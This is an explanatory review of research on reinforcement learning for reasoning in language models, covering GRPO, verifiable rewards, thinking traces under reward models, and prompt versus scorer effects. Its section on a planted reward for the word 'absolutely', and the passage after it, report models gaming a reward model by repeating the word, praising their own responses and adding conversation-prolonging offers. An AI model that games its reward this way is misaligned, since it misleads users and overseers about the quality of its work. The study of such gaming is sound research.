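In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained on correct responses alone, which also supports the explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes it as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and larger in a later variant called GSPO. It's also unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* covers whole responses and shows no division by length.

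Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight responses, GRPO gives a correct response an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one, and +1.00 if four are correct. Subtracting the mean alone would give 0.875 and 0.5, so the division widens the gap. It therefore gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. *What Broke & Why* calls this a mistake, because evenly split groups carry the most information.

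### What base models can already do

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already checked itself before this training, so the reward did not create the behavior. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH questions and found a fair number of self-reflections in its responses, with words such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero produced more of them on the same questions, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. Self-reflection may still be useful, since a model may well check itself more often on the questions it finds hard.

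The base model's training text may explain this habit. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, in Science News, reports that DeepSeek acknowledged the text it collected from the internet could have included the outputs of other companies' models. A base model may therefore have been trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins, even if its developers did not intend this.

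The prompt can also make the reward seem more powerful than it is. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another base model from Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 26.5% with the model family's usual template, and 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. A training run that starts from R1-Zero's template would show a large improvement, but much of it would come from recovering skills that the template had suppressed.

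In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated over and over. One such problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a selection of 500 questions from MATH, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with 1,209 training problems. Almost every other problem they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. One of these asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048.

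A single problem can't contain the mathematics needed for hundreds of others. The base model could also nearly solve the sail problem already. In 128 attempts, it usually got everything right up to the cube root, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is more accurate than the 12.8 marked correct in the training data. Accuracy on the sail problem reached its maximum within 100 steps, but scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Self-reflective words also became more common in the answers to those other problems. Late in training, the model's reasoning about the sail became unreadable text in several languages mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to other questions remained clear and accurate.

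Wang and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the model learning to format its answers properly, both when trained on one problem and when trained on the full set. They also raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points without any reward for correct answers, using only a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. The untrained model scored 61.8% on MATH500 when they left out the template. Their testing procedure differed in some details, but compared with that score, the best result from training on a single problem was a gain of about 12 points, rather than the headline 38.

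### Whether RLVR adds ability or draws it out

These findings fit the view, which researchers call sharpening, that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that if the correct answer is among a base model's fifteen most probable guesses, training can move it to the top.

Researchers usually test this by comparing a model's accuracy on one attempt with its success over many. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

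pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model is succeeding more often on questions it could already solve, not solving new ones. When the answers are short numbers, though, some successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses.

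Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found this pattern in two small Qwen models, repeating an earlier result by Yue and colleagues. They also sorted the training questions by how often the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had solved them in 256 attempts. Training raised the success rate by 36.6 points on questions the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. Among test questions in that lower range, about one in six dropped to no successes.

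Kim and colleagues trace this to groups of responses that are all right or all wrong. Responses to a very hard question are usually all wrong, so easier questions determine how the parameters change. Those changes can make a rare correct solution to the hard question even rarer.

Another of their experiments counts against the simplest version of sharpening. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should benefit about as much from imitating its own correct responses. Kim and colleagues trained it on up to eight of these per question, and its test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. When it imitated responses from the model trained with RLVR, its accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to that model's own 74.8%. The RLVR responses were evidently better to learn from, although they were not noticeably longer and did not use words such as "wait" noticeably more often. Kim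 and colleagues infer that the base model could not have produced responses of this quality. It may have been able to produce them very rarely, but even then reinforcement did more than repeat the solutions they sampled from the base model.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside the network in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They identified recurring reasoning behaviours in the internal activity of reasoning models, then looked for directions in the base model's activity that would produce the same behaviours. They added these directions while the base model wrote, at moments chosen with the help of the reasoning model, and measured how much of the difference in performance this explained. The directions were already in the base model, which suggests that a reasoning model learns largely when to use them. But the method recovered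 very different amounts of performance for models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate another model's traces, so the title's claim can't describe both equally well.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined thirteen versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved as it learned to solve school arithmetic problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also planted errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers (probes) to detect them from the model's internal activity. The probes did about equally well on every version. A similar probe could easily tell early versions from late ones by their activity at the final answer, but could barely do so by their activity during the reasoning steps.

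Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes what the model outputs without changing how it represents errors in arithmetic. This is a narrow result about one small model that improved by only three points. The first version they examined had already had 200 steps of RLVR, so they would have missed any earlier changes. The pass@256 figures come from 128 problems, so the increase amounts to three problems. Although a stable probe indicates that information about errors was present throughout, the model might still have learned to use it better.

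There is good evidence that, in small models and short training runs, training draws out ability the model already has. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, cite studies on both sides, including some in which carefully designed training extended the range of problems a model could solve. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a model can complete each step of a ten-step proof but almost never all ten in a row, learning to do so reliably is useful whether or not we call it a new ability.

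### When checking answers shortens the reasoning

A verifiable reward can also lead a model to write less. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on stories about what people believe. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look for the marble in the basket because she doesn't know Anne moved it. Harder questions involve nested beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is.

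Lu and colleagues trained models with GRPO, rewarding them for the correct answer and for putting their reasoning between markers. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate only the correct answers. The table gives accuracy on the Hi-ToM benchmark.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After GRPO | After imitating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
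| 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3 billion | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| 7 billion | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter under GRPO, while its accuracy almost doubled. The smallest models often repeated the final answer in place of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses stayed about the same length. A version of it built for longer texts also wrote traces with useful content. GPT-4o-mini answered the hardest questions more accurately than the much larger DeepSeek V3 when Lu and colleagues gave it those traces with the concluding sentence removed.

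Models that never wrote out their reasoning did at least as well on these questions (last column of the table), so the questions don't require it. The stories come from templates, and a model can apparently learn rules that fit them. Long traces therefore did little to help a small model, and may have lowered its accuracy because it made mistakes in tracking beliefs. GRPO's division by length could also have helped shorten the small model's responses, because it favours short responses once most are correct. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter model also became accurate and its responses didn't get shorter.

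A task that does require written work gave a similar result for a different reason. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models descriptions of ten yes-or-no variables that influence one another, along with all the relevant probabilities. A question might ask how likely one variable is to be "yes" when another has been observed or deliberately set. To answer, the model has to add up the probabilities of many combinations of the other variables (marginalisation). An answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true distribution.

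Before training, models of all sizes tried to write out the procedure. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely succeeded, and after RLVR it mostly gave a number without calculating. It did better when fine-tuned on the answers alone. The 7- and 32-billion models kept calculating after RLVR, made fewer errors in their derivations, and shifted towards removing one or two variables at a time, which avoids very long sums. On questions about observing or setting a variable, both did better with RLVR than with fine-tuning on answers. Written steps helped the 32-billion model so much that it beat its answer-only counterpart even before any training.

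GRPO's length division is an unlikely cause here, because Lu and colleagues used a version that weights all tokens equally. The format reward, which made up a fifth of the total reward, may have mattered more. A brief answer is easier to format correctly than one at the end of a long calculation. When every response in a group is wrong, only the format reward can differ between them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales even that small difference up to advantages of the usual size.

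Both experiments suggest that RLVR encourages deliberate reasoning only if written steps make a given model more likely to answer correctly on a given task. In the formula for the worked example, p_long must exceed p_short. Small models did not meet this condition on the belief questions, because short answers could succeed, or on the causal questions, because written steps almost never led to a correct answer. The comparison has to be between responses to the same prompt. Before training, even the 3-billion model did better on causal questions when prompted to reason than when prompted to answer directly, but GRPO never compares responses to those two prompts. Lambert similarly suggests that models first needed a certain level of ability, since reasoning training succeeded only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

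Meeting the condition in training doesn't guarantee that a model will reason well elsewhere. Pang and Wang gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the code of a function that transforms strings of digits and asked for two inputs that would produce a given output. The model could work backwards through the function or guess whole strings and test them. Working backwards is more efficient because one step can rule out many candidates, and Pang and Wang show mathematically how a reward for the final answer alone can favour such steps. After RLVR, the model worked backwards in 85% of its responses to new problems of the same difficulty and was about 90% accurate.

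On three harder sets of problems, the model worked backwards less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose outputs differed in length from their inputs. In most of the failures, the model listed guesses until it reached the token limit, so its worst reasoning was also some of its longest. Adding functions with only one valid input to the training set made the model work backwards nearly twice as often on the harder problems and greatly improved its accuracy on them. Accuracy on the original kind of problem hardly changed. The strategy was thus fragile even on problems of the same form, despite a good score on the training task. Transfer to open-ended tasks such as meal planning would be a much larger step.

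## What happens when a model must think and a reward model scores the result

GRPO can reinforce only what the model has written. In the bat-and-ball example, half of the responses began with algebra, so GRPO could compare them with the short ones. In ordinary RLHF, the model answers every prompt directly. If it writes eight meal plans, the reward model may give the highest score to the one that uses the same lentils on two evenings, and training then makes similar plans more likely. But none of the eight plans came with a reasoning trace, so training cannot make such traces more likely.

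The formula from the bat-and-ball example applies here too, once the average scores with and without a trace, m_trace and m_direct, replace the success rates. If a share q of n responses have a trace, their advantages add up to

total push towards traces = n × q × (1 − q) × (m_trace − m_direct) / standard deviation

If none of the eight meal plans has a trace, q and the push are both 0, however much a trace would have helped. The push is also 0 when all eight have a trace, which limits what the experiments below can establish.

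An assistant rarely writes a reasoning trace by chance, because developers usually teach it to imitate finished responses, which seldom include the thoughts that led to them. It can still reason inside its response, as it does when it shows its working on a mathematics problem, but this works badly for an email because the reader doesn't want the planning notes. To train a model to deliberate on open-ended tasks, developers therefore need to add two things to RLHF: a format that makes the model write a trace, and software that removes the trace before the reward model scores the response.

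### Prompting a model to think, then training it

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) made both additions in *Thinking LLMs*, using a method they call thought preference optimisation (TPO). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant that Meta had already trained to answer directly. In one prompt, they asked it to write down its thoughts before responding, and in a more specific prompt, they asked for a draft response and an evaluation of the draft.

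For each instruction, the model wrote eight outputs. A judge model scored only the responses, and Wu and colleagues paired the outputs with the best and worst responses. Each pair included the traces, so DPO made both the better response and the trace behind it more probable. They repeated this for up to four rounds, each with 5,000 new instructions, and trained a second copy of the model in the same way without traces. They also lowered the judge's scores for long responses, because some judges favour length and the responses would otherwise have kept growing.

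The table gives results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 user requests. An LLM judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length. The figures are for the specific prompt.

| Training rounds | Direct response | Trace, then response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
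| 3 | 45.2 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

Before training, asking for thoughts made the responses considerably worse. The general prompt lowered the score almost as much, to 17.3. The version with traces overtook the direct one in the second round of training. The paper's headline comparison uses each version's best round, 52.5 with traces against 48.4 without. When both had trained for four rounds, the lead was 2.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, the best scores were 37.3 with traces and 33.0 without, but when a different judge was used in training, the direct version led in every round.

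Bhaskar and colleagues found an even larger loss from prompting alone in a model almost nine times the size. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 42.0 on AlpacaEval when it answered as usual and 21.8 with a system prompt to plan first. Its score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, fell from 16.3 to −14.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, and its creative writing score fell from 59.4 to 54.8.

One likely reason is that developers had optimised these assistants heavily for direct responses and not at all for using a plan. Thinking first also shortened the responses, from about 2,900 characters when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered directly to 1,700 after the general thought prompt and 1,300 after the specific one. Shorter responses can't be the whole explanation, since one round of training raised the score for the general prompt from 17.3 to 32.7 while the responses became slightly shorter still.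 Models already trained to reason are a different case, because they have had the practice these two lacked.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two trained versions on twenty categories of instruction. The version with traces did well in some categories that people rarely associate with reasoning, including marketing, health and translation. But the order of the categories changed a good deal with the judge and the thought prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish which kinds of request benefit most. In some failures, the model drafted and evaluated repeatedly and then gave a wrong answer or no answer.

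When the researchers asked for only the final number on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the direct version's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 51.3% over four rounds, and one version with traces fell from 57.2% to 10.2%. Most versions stayed close to their original accuracy with ordinary prompts, which let the models show their working in the response. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were about mathematics.

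### The RLMT experiment

TPO collects a batch of outputs, trains on the best and worst, and repeats the process. RLMT, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, scores fresh responses at every step and can use GRPO. It also usually begins by showing the model example reasoning traces instead of relying on a prompt.

For this warm start, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote a plan and then a response for each of about 6,000 prompts, and the smaller model learned to imitate both. Gemini's own trace is hidden, so it wrote the plans on request. The reinforcement learning used about 7,500 other prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the model wrote eight traces with responses. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored only the responses, not the traces, and GRPO compared the eight scores. The main runs lasted 120 steps, compared with 10,400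 for R1-Zero.

Each thinking model had a counterpart that answered directly. The counterpart learned to imitate the same Gemini responses with the plans removed, then trained on the same prompts with the same reward model and algorithm. The comparison is unusually well controlled because even the direct models learned from responses that Gemini had planned.

Bhaskar and colleagues started with the base and assistant ("Instruct") versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained the two base models without a warm start, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. In those runs, each prompt began with a fixed introduction describing a conversation in which the assistant first plans its response. The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks: WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 2. LLM judges score all three, and the average can be negative because WildBench scores can be negative.

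| Starting model | Before RL, direct | Before RL, with trace | After RL, direct | After RL, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm start | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, warm start | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, warm start | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, warm start | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
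| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The version with traces scored higher in all six pairs. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 44.0 against 35.8, and its version with traces led on each of the three benchmarks. That version also outscored GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on WildBench and AlpacaEval, though not on Arena-Hard (22.9 against 32.1). These scores are based on ratings of chat responses by LLM judges, and training with the reward model optimized for something similar, so they don't show that the model matched GPT-4o in general.

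Some of these leads existed before reinforcement learning. In the two warm-started base models, the version with traces was ahead by 4.4 and 6.8 points after imitating Gemini, and its lead shrank to 3.3 and 3.7 during reinforcement learning. In the two assistants, the lead grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points and from 4.0 to 7.4. The runs without a warm start are the best evidence that the models learned to use their traces from the reward itself. In those runs, the planning format made the untrained models slightly worse, and the whole lead of more than five points appeared during reinforcement learning.

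Traces also helped the warm-started models under DPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict scores, except that Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.2 under PPO both with and without traces. The result didn't depend on using Gemini as the teacher, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 36.7 with traces and 33.2 without when GPT-4.1-mini took that role. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B with TPO for comparison. TPO scored 27.0 after a warm start and −4.6 without one, while RLMT scored 35.4 and 15.6.

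An LLM judge and a reward model may both favor responses that people don't, so Bhaskar and colleagues also ranked responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They used 50 WildBench prompts and three models: the two warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with traces and one that answers directly, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The version with traces beat the direct version on 62% of the prompts and the larger model on 60%. The two small models wrote responses of similar length, so length probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The result agrees with the LLM judges but is weak evidence alone, because if the two small models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 19 would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

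### How the traces changed

During training without a warm start, Llama-3.1-8B's traces and responses both grew longer. This resembles R1-Zero, although the traces stayed far shorter. Under TPO, the average trace instead shrank over four rounds, by 61% with the general thought prompt and by 30% with the specific one. The TPO penalty on long responses might account for some of the difference, since a short response needs less planning. The starting points also differed, because a base model doesn't already plan its responses, so training had no planning to shorten.

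Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the length of the reasoning trace mattered by changing it after training, in the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B. They cut the trace off before 128 tokens, left it alone, or extended short traces by adding "Wait, let's re-analyze the plan to make a better response".

| Trace length | Chat average | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 128 tokens | 27.2 | 73.3 |
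| About 260 tokens (unchanged) | 35.4 | 80.9 |
| Over 512 tokens | 37.5 | 82.7 |

Changing the trace changed the quality of the response, which is some evidence that the response depended on the trace. But the model did worse with a shortened trace than its direct partner, which scored 32.1 on chat with no trace. Cutting a plan off halfway probably hurts the response in itself, because the model never had to work from a partial plan in training. The improvement from longer traces is better evidence, though it is small for twice the tokens.

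The content of the traces changed as well. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning and had it name the traits that differed. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the two models on each trait across all 1,024 WildBench prompts. With only the warm start, the model typically planned linearly, dividing a response into sections and subsections and working through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it more often began by listing the constraints in the request, then grouped related ideas, then settled the details. It also revised earlier parts of the plan. Asked for a series of tweets, for example, it listed what the user had specified, planned how the tweets would follow one another, and noted what needed changing before it wrote the final version.

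The reward model was never given the traces, so it didn't reward any of these habits directly. A writing teacher might recommend the same habits. However, one language model both named the habits and counted them, from the text of the plans alone. The comparison doesn't show which of the new habits, if any, improved the responses.

### Where thinking did not help

The advantage was mostly in chat. Each cell of this table gives the figure for the direct version after GRPO, followed by the figure for the version with traces.

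| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 84.2 / 80.9 | 60.9 / 65.7 | 83.6 / 84.3 | 72.6 / 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | 18.8 / 19.4 | 65.0 / 64.4 | 50.6 / 45.2 | 65.8 / 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.8 / 36.4 | 38.4 / 46.8 | 61.2 / 57.1 | 63.0 / 60.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 61.2 / 61.7 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 71.7 / 70.0 | 73.1 / 71.5 |

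Thinking traces improved creative writing in three model pairs and hurt it in the Llama-3.1-8B pair. The Llama result may not be due to chance, because the direct version also wrote better fiction than the thinking version in repeat runs with two other reward models. But the direct version wrote slightly worse fiction when GPT-4.1-mini supplied the warm start.

On MATH-500, the versions with reasoning traces were ahead after the warm start, but the direct versions then caught up or overtook them. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to a reward model trained mostly on general chat. Another possible reason is that a direct response to a mathematics problem may already include the working.

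IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as replying without commas. The scores of all four versions with traces fell by 6 to 20 points during reinforcement learning. The researchers blame the reward model, which is poor at judging whether a response follows such instructions. If a reply with three commas scores as well as one with none, training doesn't reward the model for planning to avoid them. A simple verifier would probably have worked better.

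### A better or worse scorer

The choice of reward model mattered a great deal, as we would expect if planning improves only what the reward model can detect. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B runs with a newer version of Skywork and with ArmoRM, a generally weaker reward model. The chat averages were as follows.

| Reward model | Direct | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 |
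| Skywork (main experiment) | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 33.1 | 39.0 |

Traces helped with all three reward models, but replacing ArmoRM with either version of Skywork helped far more. With ArmoRM, the model's WildBench score fell during training, from −1.6 to −5.9. But in the run with traces and the stronger Skywork V2, the general knowledge score fell from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7.

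The best results in *Thinking LLMs* also used ArmoRM as the judge, so a reward model that fails under one training method can work under another. That earlier method corrected the scores for length and used them only to pick a best and a worst response. GRPO uses how far apart the scores are, so it may be affected more if those differences are uninformative.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, report a related problem with generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. In the paper's tests, these models ranked responses much better than ordinary reward models, but the advantage largely disappeared when training used the probability of the verdict as a score. Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare the sampled responses with one another or with a few fixed ones, and based the reward on the resulting ranking. With the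 same judge, this change in how the reward was calculated raised the trained model's AlpacaEval score from 35.8% to 41.3%.

When Bhaskar and colleagues had their reward model score the trace as well as the response, Llama-3.1-8B's average across the main experiment's seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suggest that a model trained to compare finished responses has no sound basis for judging the rough reasoning in a trace.

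Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, had more success with a scorer designed for the purpose. For each training prompt, GPT-4o looked at a preferred and a rejected response and listed the considerations that made one better, such as a constraint or a trade-off in the request. During training, another language model rated how well each new trace covered the list. Good traces tend to accompany good responses, so simply adding the two scores would partly reward the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues therefore paid a bonus only for the part of the trace score that the response score didn't predict:

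bonus ∝ max(0, trace score − α × response score)

Here α is a running estimate of the usual ratio between the two scores. An LLM judge compared responses from five small models, each trained with and without the bonus. On average over three sets of prompts, the version with the bonus won 8 to 11 percentage points more often than it lost. Removing the correction for overlap reduced this margin by 2 to 9 points. Scoring the trace can therefore work, although leaving it unscored was better than applying a chat reward model to text it had never learned to judge. A scorer that rewards a trace for mentioning the right considerations also gives the model a new incentive to mention them, whether or not it uses them.

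### Mathematics training and chat

Bhaskar and colleagues found little sign that learning to reason about mathematics also teaches a model to plan a good email. Models that had learned to reason from mathematics problems scored 10 to 25 points below the RLMT models on chat and creative writing. Many of the models compared had different training histories, so the researchers also trained the two warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B on chat prompts, mathematics prompts, or both.

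The mathematics set included only problems that at least one of the two versions solved between 20% and 80% of the time. This avoids many groups in which every answer gets the same reward. A verifier scored the mathematics answers, and Skywork scored the chat responses. The mixed run alternated between chat batches and mathematics batches. As before, each table cell gives the direct version first.

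| Training prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm start only) | 13.0 / 18.8 | 26.8 / 29.7 | −10.6 / −1.6 |
| Chat | 18.8 / 19.4 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 33.2 / 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 21.4 / 24.0 | 36.6 / 39.0 | 28.8 / 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 21.5 / 24.7 | 25.3 / 28.5 | −7.4 / −1.8 |

Training on mathematics improved mathematics scores and barely changed the thinking version's chat scores. Training on a mix of mathematics and chat achieved most of the gains on MATH-500 and WildBench, but scored 13 points lower on AlpacaEval than training on chat alone. All runs lasted 120 steps, so the mixed run included only half as much chat training. That probably explains only part of the gap, since the thinking version still scored 48.5 on AlpacaEval in a separate chat-only run with about half the prompts.

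Training on the two domains in sequence also worked less well. The researchers applied RLMT to OpenThinker2-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. Its chat scores improved but stayed below those of models trained with RLMT alone.

The mathematics runs differ from the chat runs in both the prompts and the scorer, so comparing them can't show which difference kept the skill from carrying over. The choice of prompts did affect chat scores when the reward model stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.4 on chat after training with WildChat prompts, 32.2 with UltraFeedback, a widely used and apparently easier collection of chat prompts, and 25.5 with a random sample from a broader collection that included a lot of mathematics.

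### A planted reward for one word

A model that can plan a better response might also find a flaw in the reward model sooner. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced a flaw by adding 6.81 points, half the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely". They then trained the two warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many responses used the word.

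| Training step | Direct | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The version with traces exploited the bonus about 30 steps earlier, even though it initially used the word less often. It started at a rate of 1%, so only about one in thirteen groups of eight responses contained the word. The direct version started at 3%, which put the word in more than one in five groups and gave it more early opportunities to learn from the bonus. Both ended up using the word in nearly every response, so traces affected how soon the models exploited the bonus but not how fully. The experiment covers one word and one pair of models, and it doesn't show why the version with traces was faster.

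The researchers also looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted by comparing responses before and after ordinary training. Responses from both versions grew by about 170 words. The direct version added roughly seven bullet points per response, and the thinking version added three. The share of responses that praised themselves, for example as comprehensive, rose by 22 percentage points in the thinking version and 11 in the direct one. The share ending with an offer intended to keep the conversation going rose by 23 and 18 points, respectively. These habits may raise a reward model's score without helping anyone.

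### What the required trace leaves open

The format required a trace in every RLMT run, while the model answered directly in every comparison run, so q in the formula for the push towards traces was close to 1 in the RLMT runs and 0 in the comparison runs. GRPO therefore never compared responses with and without a trace to the same prompt. It only favoured the traces that led to better responses. The experiments show that thinking can help under a preference reward, but not that such a reward would lead a model to start thinking by itself.

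Of the study's results, the growth in trace length comes closest to supporting that stronger claim. Llama-3.1-8B had to write a trace and could have reduced it to a sentence, but its traces grew longer. Its responses also grew longer, though, so the longer traces may partly reflect the extra planning those responses needed.

The evidence is more direct for verifiable rewards. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, which has both a thinking mode and a direct mode. Researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 256 questions and rewarded only correct answers. A single GRPO update on these responses moved the model's internal activity towards its thinking mode. Reinforcing the correct responses and penalising the wrong ones each had this effect.

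A preference reward could well have discouraged the models in *Thinking LLMs* from thinking at first. Before training, asking for thoughts cut the AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 17.3, so if a group had contained responses with and without traces, those with traces would probably have scored lower. The difference m_trace − m_direct would have been negative, and training would have made traces rarer before the model had learned to use them. After the warm start in RLMT, responses with traces had the higher chat average in all four models, so the same reward might then have favoured thinking. Requiring a trace at the beginning, or teaching one by imitation, gives the model time to learn how to plan before training compares planned responses with direct ones.

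## Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the scorer, as they did in Bhaskar and colleagues' mathematics and chat runs. If a model trained with a verifier is better at algebra and a model trained with a reward model is better at meal plans, either the prompts or the scorer could be the cause.

To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. They can only partly do this, because they can't combine chat prompts with a verifier. A reward model can score a mathematics solution as easily as a meal plan, but a verifier has nothing to compare a meal plan with.

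### One recipe, three kinds of prompt

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the possible combinations of rewards and prompts. Each main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings. The mathematics prompts were competition problems from MATH. The web prompts were questions with known answers that an earlier project had collected online, mostly about science and engineering. One is how much work friction does when someone drags a 150 kg mass 10 metres. The chat prompts came from UltraFeedback and include a request for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concern mathematics or statistics.

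In one set of runs, a rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a small model compared the web answers with the reference answers. In parallel runs on the same prompts, the reward model Skywork V2 scored the whole response without seeing the reference answer. Each model went through its prompts fifteen times, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores come from an LLM judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

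| Prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH500, neither the prompts nor the scorer made much difference. The five trained models scored within 2.2 points of one another, close to the 2.0-point gap Yin and colleagues found when they trained another configuration twice with different random seeds. A model trained on travel questions and science projects did as well as one trained on competition problems. The verifier had a small advantage only on the harder AIME problems, where the mathematics run with a verifier scored 14.3% and the chat run scored 11.7%.

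On AlpacaEval, the scorer and the prompts both mattered, and changing either one had a larger effect when the other was changed too. Starting from mathematics prompts and a verifier, changing only the scorer added 4.4 points, and changing only the prompts to web questions added 5.2. Changing both added 17.9, which is 8.3 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 8.3 points can't be credited to either factor alone. Yin and colleagues suggest that the scorer matters when prompts leave room for responses to differ in more than the final answer. For example, correct explanations of friction can differ a good deal in clarity, while a reader may find correct solutions to a competition problem nearly equivalent.

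The paper concludes that gains on open-ended tasks require a reward model. It has no run that combines chat prompts with a verifier, so this conclusion rests on the mathematics and web runs. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same web verifier on 46 times as many prompts, gives it some support. That model scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so training on more verifiable questions apparently doesn't make up for a reward that doesn't judge quality.

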